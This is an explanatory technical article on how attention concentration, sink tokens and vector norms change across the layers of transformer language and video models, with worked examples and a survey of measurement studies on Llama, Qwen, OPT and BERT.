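# How attention activity and sparsity change across layers in transformer models

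## What is measured inside an attention layer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, through a stack of layers. The layers have the same design but different weights, which are the numbers set by training. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the architecture in 2017, and most large language models still use it. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from the ones before it. Within a layer, only attention carries information between tokens, while the other steps process each token separately.

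Attention runs in parallel units called heads. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 32 layers with 1,024 heads in all, and the largest has 126 layers with 16,128. Heads near the input behave differently from heads in the middle or near the output. Researchers describe these differences partly by activity, meaning the size of the vectors that attention computes, and partly by sparsity, meaning how few tokens a head draws on. The arithmetic of a layer explains why a head that concentrates heavily on one token often adds almost nothing to the layer's output.

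### One layer, step by step

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

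Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the layer that the Llama models use, a design that strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Let $h_i$ be the stream of token $i$ as it enters the layer, with $d$ entries. The attention block first makes a rescaled copy:

$$x_i = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert}$$

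The double bars stand for the norm, or length, of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each scaled copy $x_i$ therefore has length $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the length of $h_i$. Real models also multiply each entry by a learned factor, which Sun and colleagues fold into the next matrix. The stream itself is not scaled. This arrangement is called the pre-norm design. Doubling $h_i$ does not change $x_i$, so a longer stream vector does not by itself produce longer vectors inside the attention block.

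Each head multiplies the copies by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query of token $i$ is what the head compares with the keys of the tokens visible to it, and the value is the content that a token passes on. These vectors are much shorter lists than the stream, often 64 or 128 entries. The comparison is a dot product, which depends on both lengths and on the angle $\theta_{ij}$ between the two vectors:

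$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{\lVert q_i \rVert \, \lVert k_j \rVert \cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position. This changes the angles between them but not their lengths.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

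The weights are all positive and sum to 1, so a head's total weight is the same even when no earlier token is useful. Because of the exponential, scaling up the scores also concentrates the weight on the tokens with the highest scores. If two visible tokens have scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the query vector becomes five times as long but keeps its direction, the scores become 5 and 0, and the weights become 0.993 and 0.007.

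What remains is mixing and writing. The head averages the values according to the weights, an output matrix converts the result back to the width of the stream, and the layer adds up the contributions of all its heads:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_i = \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i W_O, \qquad h_i' = h_i + a_i$$

The vector $a_i$ is the attention output. A feed-forward block then takes a rescaled copy of $h_i'$ as input and adds its output $m_i$ to $h_i'$, and the sum $h_i' + m_i$ enters the next layer. Software usually concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding the outputs together. They also observe that which tokens a head attends to is separable from what it copies from them. The first depends on queries and keys, and the second depends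 on values and the output matrix. Sparsity is a property of the first, while the size of the output depends on both.

### Measures of size

The simplest measure of activity is the norm of a query, key, value or output vector. Norms are easy to compute but harder to compare across layers. In the layer above, multiplying every entry of $W_V$ by ten and dividing every entry of $W_O$ by ten would make every value vector ten times longer without changing the model's behaviour. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can be rescaled in the same way. A difference in raw value norms between two layers may therefore reflect only how training divided a scale factor between $W_V$ and $W_O$.

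Value norms vary enough between layers in real models for this to matter. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that in Llama-3.2-3B a value norm of 1.0 may be the largest of any head in layer 1 and the smallest of any head in layer 28. They therefore also score each head relative to the average of its own layer, which makes heads at different depths comparable but removes any trend in the layer average itself.

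The attention output $a_i$ escapes the ambiguity, since $W_O$ has already acted on it. Its importance still depends on what it is added to. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, therefore divide one by the other:

$$\text{relative write size} = \frac{\lVert a_i \rVert}{\lVert h_i \rVert}$$

For the feed-forward block, they use $\lVert m_i \rVert / \lVert h_i + a_i \rVert$. The division matters because the stream generally grows with depth and the next block receives only a rescaled copy of it, so the effect of a write depends on its size relative to the total. If an attention output is perpendicular to the stream, a relative size of 0.1 turns the stream by about 6 degrees, and a relative size of 0.01 turns it by about half a degree.

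Relative write size does not measure direction, so Csordás and colleagues also compute the cosine similarity, from −1 to 1, between the output and the stream. They interpret a positive value as strengthening what the stream already contains, a negative value as erasing it, and a value near zero as writing something new. They caution that when a layer writes new material while also erasing or strengthening old material, the new material does not show up in the cosine.

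### Measures of concentration

Attention entropy summarises how widely a head spreads its weights. For a query that can see $n$ tokens,

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j \ln A_j$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It approaches 0 as the weight concentrates on one token and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ tokens receive equal weight. This maximum rises with the length of the text, so raw entropies from texts of different lengths are not comparable. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) correct for this by dividing entropy by $\ln n$, which gives a value between 0 and 1. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) instead reports raw entropy in nats and warns that the maximum differs between its models.

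The exponential $e^{H}$ is easier to picture because it is the effective number of attended tokens. If a head divides all its weight equally among five tokens, $e^{H}$ is exactly 5. Li and colleagues also use a related count, the number of positions needed to accumulate a fixed amount of attention.

Studies differ in how they compute the entropy of a layer. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* computes entropy separately for each head, whereas Li and colleagues average the weights over all the heads in a layer and then compute one entropy. Averaging the weights first gives a value equal to or higher than the mean of the per-head entropies. For example, if two heads each put nearly all their weight on a different token, each head has an entropy near zero, but their averaged weights are split between the two tokens and have an entropy near 0.69 nats.

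Low entropy means that a head concentrates its attention on a few tokens, but it does not show which tokens those are or how far away they are. In Qwen3 models, Li and colleagues found that the tokens with the most concentrated attention could draw on slightly more distant context than the rest. Attention entropy is also a poor proxy for the model's confidence about the next word. Across 97,995 generated tokens, they measured a correlation of only −0.19 between attention entropy and the entropy of the prediction.

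Threshold sparsity, a cruder measure, is the share of attention weights below a stated cutoff. It is the natural measure for methods that skip small weights to save computation, but with a fixed cutoff it depends on the number of visible tokens, $n$. When $n$ is 1,000, a perfectly uniform head gives each token a weight of 0.001, so a cutoff of 0.01 counts it as 100% sparse even though its attention is as diffuse as possible. Comparisons are therefore valid only at the same $n$ or with a cutoff proportional to $1/n$.

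The sink ratio looks at one token in particular, usually the first. In many models that token draws a great deal of attention whatever it means; the measurements in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) often put its share above half outside the two bottom layers. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the weight that a head gives to the first token over all $T$ positions in a text, and then count the heads for which the average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

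$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink ratio} = \text{share of heads with } \alpha_1 > \epsilon$$

They use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens, and concede that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. The text length has to be fixed because short texts raise the average. The first token can attend only to itself, which contributes a weight of 1, and the next few tokens have few others to attend to. A head that spreads its attention uniformly has $\alpha_1 = 0.34$ on a text of 8 tokens, enough to count as a sink head, but only $\alpha_1 = 0.07$ on 64 tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* sets the threshold at 0.8, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the average weight without a threshold. A figure of 60% may therefore mean that 60% of heads pass some threshold, or that the average head gives the first token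 60% of its attention.

### Other things called sparse

So far, sparsity has meant that a head attends to few tokens. The word also describes vectors in which few coordinates are active. This second kind is measured by the share of near-zero coordinates, meaning the proportion of entries whose absolute value falls below a stated cutoff. It does not show how many tokens a head attends to. Sun and colleagues use "sparse" in this second sense to describe what RMSNorm does to a vector with an extreme entry. If one of a vector's 4,096 entries is 1,000 and the others are 1, RMSNorm rescales the large entry to about 64 and each of the others to about 0.06, so for practical purposes only one coordinate is active.

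Unlike a norm, a count of near-zero coordinates depends on the trained model's particular axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that, if the learned factors in the normalisation step are set aside, one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model does. The rotation would preserve every norm but could turn a vector with one active coordinate into a vector with thousands.

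In a third usage, a model is sparse when it needs only some of its heads. Testing this requires an intervention, because a head's weights and vectors don't show whether the model can do without it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the outputs of heads they suspected were unnecessary to zero in 14 models and checked the effect on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. Which heads they could switch off varied with the input, so the finding does not mean that 12% of heads are never needed.

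Researchers used twelve scores to identify heads that may be inactive, including attention entropy, the average weight on the first token, value norms and the norm of a head's output. The scores selected different heads. When each was set to select about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, any two selections overlapped by at most 0.58 (heads in both divided by heads in either). The output norm relative to the layer average was the best score for finding inactive heads in 8 of the 14 models and among the best three in 13. Searching by first-token attention alone missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% of the total.

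### Three heads and eight tokens

Heads with equally concentrated attention weights can produce outputs of different sizes. For example, suppose a query can attend to 8 tokens. Head A puts 0.93 of its attention on the first token and 0.01 on each of the other seven. Head B puts 0.93 on a later token that is relevant to the prediction and 0.01 on each of the rest. Head C puts 0.125 on every token. The first token's value vector has norm 0.1, and all the others have norm 1.

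The entropy of heads A and B is the same sum in a different order:

$$-0.93 \ln 0.93 - 7 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.067 + 0.322 = 0.39 \text{ nats}$$

The directions of the value vectors are unspecified, so we can only bound the length of the mixed value. Head A's mixed value has length at most $0.93 \times 0.1 + 7 \times 0.01 = 0.163$, reached when all the value vectors point the same way. Head B's has length at least $0.93 - 6 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.869$, reached when all the other value vectors point opposite to the relevant token's.

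| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2.08 |
| Entropy divided by ln 8 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Effective number of tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Share of weights below 0.05 | 88% | 88% | 0% |
| Norm of the mixed value | at most 0.163 | 0.869 to 0.991 | 0 to 0.888 |

Heads A and B are identical by every measure of spread, including entropy, but they differ in two ways. B's mixed value is more than five times as long as A's, even in the least favourable case. B is also selective, meaning that it concentrates on a token because of its content, while A concentrates on a fixed position.

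Of the three heads, Head C has the least determined mixed-value norm. The norm is 0.33 if the head's eight value vectors are mutually orthogonal, close to 0.89 if they point in the same direction, and zero if they cancel. A diffuse head can therefore be more active than a concentrated one, or not active at all.

Measurements support the example's assumption that the first token has a short value vector. Gu and colleagues found in LLaMA3-8B that the first token's values have a much smaller norm than the mean of the other tokens, although its residual stream vector is far longer. The factor of ten is only illustrative, and the example leaves out the output matrix, which could stretch or shrink each result.

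### Weighting attention by size

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a method. Much earlier work had read attention weights directly as a record of which words a model used. They rearranged the formula for a head's output so that the value and output matrices act on each token first:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = x\, W_V W_O$$

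(They also include a bias term, which Llama-style layers omit.) The contribution of token $j$ is then the norm $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$ instead of the weight $A_{ij}$. Because $f$ contains both matrices, the arbitrary split between them doesn't affect the result. In head A, again ignoring the output matrix, the first token contributes 0.093 and each other token contributes 0.01. The first token therefore accounts for 57% of the summed norms, compared with 93% of the weights.

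Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method on 992 Wikipedia passages using BERT-base, a 12-layer encoder in which every token can attend to both earlier and later ones. Previous studies had reported that BERT's heads give large attention weights to punctuation and to the special token that separates passages. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed the large weights but found that these tokens' contributions were generally small. For the separator, weight and vector size had a rank correlation of −0.69, so high weights tended to coincide with short vectors and the two largely cancelled. Among ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. More frequent words also had shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between vector size and frequency rank), while the weights showed almost no such relation (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of uninformative words through vector size, an effect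 that cannot be seen from the weights alone.

BERT is small, reads in both directions and normalises after each block instead of before it, so these figures do not carry over to current decoders. The algebra still applies, since a head's output is a weighted sum of transformed vectors in either design. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents norm-weighting as one remedy for what attention weights leave out, and describes another that measures how close each token's contribution is to the head's final output. The second method takes direction into account, which norms do not. Under norm-weighting, two equally long contributions that point in opposite directions both score highly even though they cancel out.

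Measurements that stop at the attention output miss later steps in the layer that can still change how much each token contributes. The feed-forward block does not mix tokens, but the vector it receives already combines information from several tokens, and the block can amplify some tokens' contributions more than others. These effects are hard to separate by token because the block is nonlinear, so its output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each input. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) addressed this with integrated gradients, a technique that divides a nonlinear function's output among its inputs. They then compared maps of token-to-token contributions before and after each step, scoring the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. In GPT-2, a pre-norm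 decoder, the feed-forward network changed the map by 0.15 on average across layers, and normalisation changed it by 0.38.

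## How concentrated attention is at each depth

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Kevin Clark and colleagues (2019) found that some heads, especially in BERT's lower layers, spread their attention very broadly, typically giving no single word more than a tenth of it. In the last layer, attention from the special token at the start of the input, whose final vector is used for classification, was much broader than the average across all tokens.

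In the same year Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov, in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied the small version of GPT-2. They measured attention distance, which is how far back a token looks on average:

$$D_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(i - j)$$

The deepest layers attended furthest back. Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token from the calculation, which greatly affects this measure.

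Zhenyu Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*, measured sparsity instead and reported that over 95% of the attention weights were negligible in almost every layer of OPT, a family of decoder-only models from Meta. They were interested in sparsity because a model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, and it may not need to store them all if most tokens receive almost no attention.

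Fu (2024) studied the same question with much longer inputs, using LLaMA-2-7B-80K, a long-context version of a 32-layer Llama model. Fu gave the model a document of about 100,000 tokens with one relevant sentence hidden in the middle, and examined the attention weights as the model generated a completion of that sentence. Attention was mostly uniform in layers 1 and 2. The last layer, layer 32, also differed from layers 3 to 31.

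Attention profiles published in 2026 show a less regular pattern than these results, which could suggest that attention starts broad and narrows steadily with depth.

### Falls and rises in Qwen and Llama models

In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured entropy by layer in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA3.2-1B as groundwork for a new training method. The two Qwen models have 28 layers with 16 heads each, and the Llama model has 16 layers with 32 heads each. The researchers drew 100 items at random from each of 11 benchmarks. Five have short inputs, averaging from 78 tokens for school mathematics problems to 165 for programming tasks. The other six test retrieval and question answering over long documents, with inputs averaging 3,051 to 3,760 tokens.

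For each item, they computed the normalised entropy of every head at only the last input token, and averaged it over the heads in each layer. They chose the last token because the model predicts its next word from there, so that position has to gather whatever the prediction needs from the context. Computing one row of weights also takes much less computation than computing all of them. They cite earlier work in which entropy rose smoothly along a text, which makes the value at the last token less likely to be a fluke.

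In all three models, entropy drops sharply over the shallow layers. It climbs gradually and then declines steadily through the middle layers, rises again in the deep layers, and falls once more just before the output. This pattern held on all 11 benchmarks, even though their average input lengths differ almost fiftyfold.

Chen and colleagues call this progression universal, but three models from two families, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters, are weak evidence for that. The evidence that the profile is stable across tasks is stronger, and this stability suggests that the profile depends more on the model than on the text.

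In Qwen3-0.6B, only 7 of the 448 heads met the study's criteria for behaving the same way on all 11 benchmarks. Four stayed above a normalised entropy of 0.5, three of them in layer 1 and one in layer 2. The other three stayed below 0.06, one each in layers 4, 25 and 28. In an input of $N$ tokens, a normalised entropy of $E$ corresponds to $N^E$ effective tokens. A value of 0.5 therefore means about 9 tokens in an input of 78 and about 61 in an input of 3,760, while 0.06 means fewer than two tokens in either. The extremes follow depth to some extent, since the consistently broad heads are all in the first two layers, but the consistently narrow heads occur near both ends of the stack.

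A broad head can still be selective. When Chen and colleagues plotted attention on sample problems, the four broad heads put their weight on scattered tokens that were relevant to the answer, while the narrow heads put theirs on tokens close to the query. Masking the four broad heads also hurt the model far more than masking other heads, so their high entropy isn't just noise. They may be more selective, in the sense used here, than the narrow heads.

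Chen and colleagues plotted entropy for every head in every layer. The two Qwen models produced very similar maps, although one has vectors twice as wide as the other, while the Llama model produced a different map. The researchers infer that the arrangement of layers and heads shapes the pattern. The comparison can't establish this, because the two Qwen models share both a family and an arrangement, and the Llama model differs from them in both. A better test would be a Llama-style model with the Qwen arrangement of 28 layers of 16 heads.

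### One Llama model, measured three times

In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) measured attention in four models, including the instruction-tuned LLaMA3.2-1B, as the models wrote answers to the 790 questions of TruthfulQA. This benchmark tests whether a model gives true answers or merely plausible ones. For each new token, the researchers computed the raw entropy of every head and averaged it over the heads in each layer.

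Layer 1 had the highest attention entropy in this model, at 2.787 nats, or about 16 effective tokens. Layers 2 and 3 had the lowest, at 1.162 and 1.015. Attention was broad again from layer 7 to layer 10, with entropy peaking at 2.741 in layer 8, nearly as high as in layer 1. It was narrow again in layers 13 and 14, with entropies of 1.352 and 1.171.

Adeseye and colleagues list the five broadest and the five narrowest layers. Layer 15 is on neither list, so its entropy must lie between 1.378, the value for layer 16, and 2.321. Entropy therefore rises after layer 14 and does not rise again at layer 16, which matches the late rise and final fall that Chen and colleagues describe.

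*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) measured the base version of the same model on Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, averaging over many positions in each passage. Dangal and Shakya describe the profile as W-shaped, with a minimum of 0.91 nats at layer 3 and a middle peak of 2.25 nats at layer 8. The same two layers stand out on TruthfulQA.

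The three studies agree even though they used different texts, positions and versions of the model, and only one normalised entropy. The profile of LLaMA3.2-1B is therefore much better established than any general rule about transformers.

However, a layer's average can hide large differences between its heads. Adeseye and colleagues also computed an index of how much the heads within a layer differ. Among the ten layers they list for the Llama model, the index was highest in layer 1 (1.099) and lowest in layer 13 (0.708). Layer 1 also has the broadest attention on average, but its average describes its individual heads less well than the averages of the other listed layers describe theirs.

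### Models with other profiles

The other three models in the TruthfulQA study do not repeat the Llama pattern layer for layer.

| Model | Layers | Broadest layer (nats) | Narrowest layer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 16 | 1 (2.787) | 3 (1.015) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 9 (3.048) | 18 (1.313) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 8 (2.447) | 1 (1.196) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2 (3.153) | 25 (0.836) |

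The DeepSeek model is the clearest exception, since its first layer is the narrowest of all. The claim that early layers attend broadly therefore does not reliably hold for layer 1, even among models of about the same size. Qwen3-1.7B fits the older view best, with its broadest layer second from the bottom and its narrowest fourth from the top. This pattern is also consistent with the head measurements by Chen and colleagues, who found one of their three reliably narrow heads in layer 25 of the smaller Qwen model.

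All four models do have their broadest layer in roughly the first third of the stack. Their narrowest layers fall almost anywhere.

In some models, entropy does decline steadily with depth. Dangal and Shakya found that in OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, it fell from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23, or from about 50 effective tokens to about 2. They interpret this as gradual refinement, in which no single layer settles long-range relationships by itself. The entropy values do not test this interpretation, and they would also fall if a growing share of attention went to one fixed token.

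*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* also reports that entropy falls with depth in selected cases from two of its model families. The paper treats these profiles as exploratory and draws no general conclusion about architecture, because the sample of tasks is small and the model families differ in several ways at once.

OPT is an older design than Llama or Qwen. It adds a learned vector for each position to the input, whereas Llama models encode position by rotating queries and keys inside every layer. This or some other difference between the families could explain why one profile slopes and the other bends. Finding out which would require training models that differ in only one respect.

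#### Attention during long reasoning

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Lethe*, examined how concentration develops while a model writes out several thousand tokens of reasoning. They used two models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, one based on Llama with 8 billion parameters and one based on Qwen with 7 billion. Their measure was Hoyer sparsity, which needs no cutoff:

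$$\text{sparsity}(a) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert a \rVert_1 / \lVert a \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $a$ is the list of $n$ attention weights, $\lVert a \rVert_1$ is their sum and $\lVert a \rVert_2$ is its Euclidean norm. The value is 0 when all tokens receive equal weight and 1 when a single token receives all of it.

In the Llama-based model, the early and late layers were sparse and the middle layers dense. Apart from layer 1, LLaMA3.2-1B is similar, with a broad region in the middle. In the Qwen-based model, sparsity increased steadily with depth on one prompt but fluctuated from layer to layer on another. On the second prompt, early layers began with low sparsity and became more selective as the text grew.

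Zeng and colleagues use this evidence to argue against PyramidKV, a method for shrinking the KV cache that sets each layer's share in advance, on the assumption that lower layers are dense and upper layers sparse. If sparsity does not rise steadily with depth, such a schedule can leave too little cache for a layer that still attends to many tokens. However, the heatmaps cover only three prompts, and one of them shows sparsity increasing with depth, as PyramidKV assumes.

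These heatmaps seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that the profile barely changes across tasks, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues averaged 100 items per benchmark, which smooths out differences between individual prompts, and looked only at the end of the input. Zeng and colleagues followed single prompts through thousands of generated tokens. A model can have a stable average profile and still depart from it on a given problem. In that case, the average describes the model reasonably well but is a poor guide to how much cache a layer needs at a particular moment.

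### Video models

Video generators can be used to check whether any of this extends beyond language. They process a clip as one long sequence of tokens, and every token can attend to every other. In HunyuanVideo, 125 frames at 720p become about 115,000 tokens. The generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, running every layer at each step.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search*, measured entropy and attention distance in every layer of HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1. Both measures fell within each layer as denoising progressed, but the layers differed greatly from one another. Some kept high entropy and long distances from the first step to the last, while others stayed concentrated on nearby tokens. Wan 2.1 runs once with the text prompt and once without it, and the two runs had similar layer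 profiles.

Like the language-model studies, these results show that each layer has a characteristic degree of concentration that persists across inputs. They do not confirm the three-phase curve, because Dai and colleagues report strong variation by layer but describe no trend from shallow to deep. They also leave open whether their findings apply to language models.

Measurements on Wan 2.2, a later model, show a somewhat more recognisable pattern. *Training-free sparse attention based on cumulative energy filtering* (2026) compares two methods that skip attention computations judged unimportant. Both skipped less in two separate bands of layers: 5–8 and 20–25 in the version with 5 billion parameters, and 5–10 and 25–30 in the version with 14 billion. These bands, with a sparser stretch between them, look somewhat like the two rises in Qwen and Llama.

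The resemblance may be superficial. How much computation is skipped depends on the method as well as the model, and the newer of the two methods flattened the differences between layers. The lowest layers of Wan 2.2 are also not among its less sparse ones, whereas entropy in the three language models starts high and then falls. So far, video models support the claim that layers differ persistently, but they provide little evidence about how those differences are ordered by depth.

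### How the choice of measure bends the curve

These profiles disagree partly because the models differ and partly because researchers measured them differently. The easiest measurement choice to overlook is which query tokens to include. A token near the start of a text has few others to attend to, so averaging over all positions lowers raw entropy. If a head attends equally to every available token in a 512-token text, its entropy is 6.24 nats at the last position but averages 5.25 nats over all positions. Special positions can also differ from the average in particular layers, as Clark and colleagues found in BERT's last layer.

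#### Context length

The maximum possible entropy rises as an answer gets longer, which affects one of the main findings of the TruthfulQA study. Adeseye and colleagues compared the first fifth of each answer with the last fifth and found that raw attention entropy rose in all four models. They conclude that attention universally becomes more diffuse as an answer gets longer. Their average prompt and answer lengths can be used to roughly correct for the rising maximum, by normalising each entropy for the number of tokens visible at that stage.

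| Model | Average answer (tokens) | Raw entropy, early → late | Normalised entropy, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 360 | 1.453 → 2.119 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 133 | 2.053 → 2.621 | 0.59 → 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26 | 1.766 → 2.050 | 0.60 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 431 | 1.533 → 2.248 | 0.37 → 0.37 |

After the correction, two models become slightly more concentrated relative to the available context, one barely changes and one becomes slightly more diffuse. The correction also changes how the models rank. Relative to the available context, the DeepSeek model's attention is about as broad as Gemma's and much broader than that of Llama or Qwen. Adeseye and colleagues describe it as one of the more concentrated models, which matches its raw entropy, but its answers average only 26 tokens, and this limits how high its raw entropy can be.

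Within a single model, dividing by $\ln n$ rescales every layer equally and does not change the shape of the curve. Input length can still change the shape, because different heads respond to it differently. A head that always divides its attention equally among five tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.37 in an input of 78 tokens and 0.20 in one of 3,760, while a head that attends equally to all tokens stays at 1. If five-token heads are more common in some layers than in others, attention in those layers will appear to become more concentrated as texts get longer.

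Hoyer sparsity also depends on context length. For a head that attends equally to five tokens, it rises from 0.86 with 100 visible tokens to 0.98 with 3,000. Some of the increase in selectivity that Zeng and colleagues saw in early layers could therefore come from the growing context, even if no head attended to fewer tokens.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models on texts of the same length, at 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. At every length, the models trained on longer sequences had sparser attention, as measured by both threshold sparsity and entropy. Two models evaluated at the same length can therefore differ in how concentrated their attention is because they were trained on sequences of different lengths.

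#### Thresholds

At the 100,000 tokens used in Fu's test, almost any fixed cutoff would count even a head that attends equally to every token as completely sparse. High sparsity percentages also make large differences between layers look small. With 1,000 visible tokens, 95% sparsity leaves 50 tokens above the cutoff and 99.5% leaves 5, but this tenfold difference is barely visible on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%. The H2O result that nearly every layer exceeds 95% sparsity is therefore compatible with substantial variation by depth.

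Changing the cutoff can even reverse the order of two layers. Suppose a query sees 1,000 tokens. Head X gives half its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. Head Y divides its attention equally among 20 tokens, none of them the first.

| | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights below 0.01 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Share of weights below 0.0001 | 0% | 98% |
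| Entropy (nats) | 4.15 | 3.00 |
| Effective number of tokens | 63 | 20 |
| Entropy without the first token (nats) | 6.91 | 3.00 |

X is the sparser of the two heads at the higher cutoff, but it is not sparse at all at the lower one. It also has higher entropy, so its attention is broader.

#### The first token

The last row of the table gives the entropy when one removes the first token and rescales the other weights to sum to 1. Head X then has the highest entropy possible for 999 tokens. Its concentration came entirely from the first token, which acts as an attention sink. For a head that gives weight $p$ to the sink, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

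$$H = \underbrace{-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)}_{\text{sink or not}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

$H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the attention among all the other tokens. As $p$ approaches 1, the total entropy approaches zero, no matter how widely the head spreads the remaining attention.

Entropy in LLaMA3.2-1B falls sharply from 2.787 nats in layer 1 to 1.162 in layer 2, and the arrival of sinks could account for the whole drop. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* showed that sinks are typically weak in the lowest layers and strong above them. If a head with an entropy of 2.787 nats began to put 78% of its attention on a sink and spread the rest exactly as before, its entropy would fall to about 1.14, even though it had become no more selective among ordinary tokens. Chen and colleagues and Adeseye and colleagues both include the first token in their entropy formulas,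 so their curves can't show whether a drop comes from sinks or from greater selectivity. Separate curves for $p$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ could show the difference.

The sink has the opposite effect on average attention distance, which it inflates. A head at position 500 that gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to the previous token has an average distance of about 300 tokens, though it attends to nothing in between. Excluding the first token, the average distance is 1. Low entropy combined with a long average distance may therefore indicate a sink.

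Dangal and Shakya encountered this effect when they averaged attention at fixed distances over all layers and heads. In LLaMA3.2-1B, a token 80 positions back received about 90% less attention than one 5 positions back. At exactly 100 positions back, attention jumped to 3.7 times the 5-position value, because that distance coincided with the start of the text in their sampling scheme. They excluded that distance from their analysis. A layer-by-layer curve of average distance shows no such spike, because the sink's share is mixed into every value. Where sinks strengthen with depth, the curve will rise even if the heads' attention to all other tokens stays the same.

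## How large queries, keys, values and outputs are at each depth

A head's attention can become more concentrated because its queries and keys line up better or because the vectors are longer. Entropy does not distinguish these causes, so researchers have to measure the lengths separately. They have measured the lengths of the residual stream and the outputs added to it across the layers of many models. Most work on queries, keys and values aims to compress the KV cache, and focuses more on which coordinates are large than on how the lengths change from layer to layer.

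### Queries

Lengthening a token's query multiplies all the attention scores it assigns by the same factor, while lengthening its key changes only the scores it receives, from every query that can attend to it. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the query norm as controlling how selectively a token reads from its context, and the key norm as controlling how strongly a token attracts attention from other tokens.

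A longer key increases a token's attention weight only when the query and key point in broadly the same direction. Suppose a query attends to two tokens, one of which has a score of 0. If the other has a score of 2, it receives 88% of the weight, and doubling the length of its key raises this to 98%. If its score is −2, it receives 12%, and doubling the length of its key cuts this to 2%.

Some recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, remove most of these differences with a step called QK-Norm. Before the dot product, QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard length, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain that is the same for all tokens. In these models, differences in query norm between layers mostly reflect the gains.

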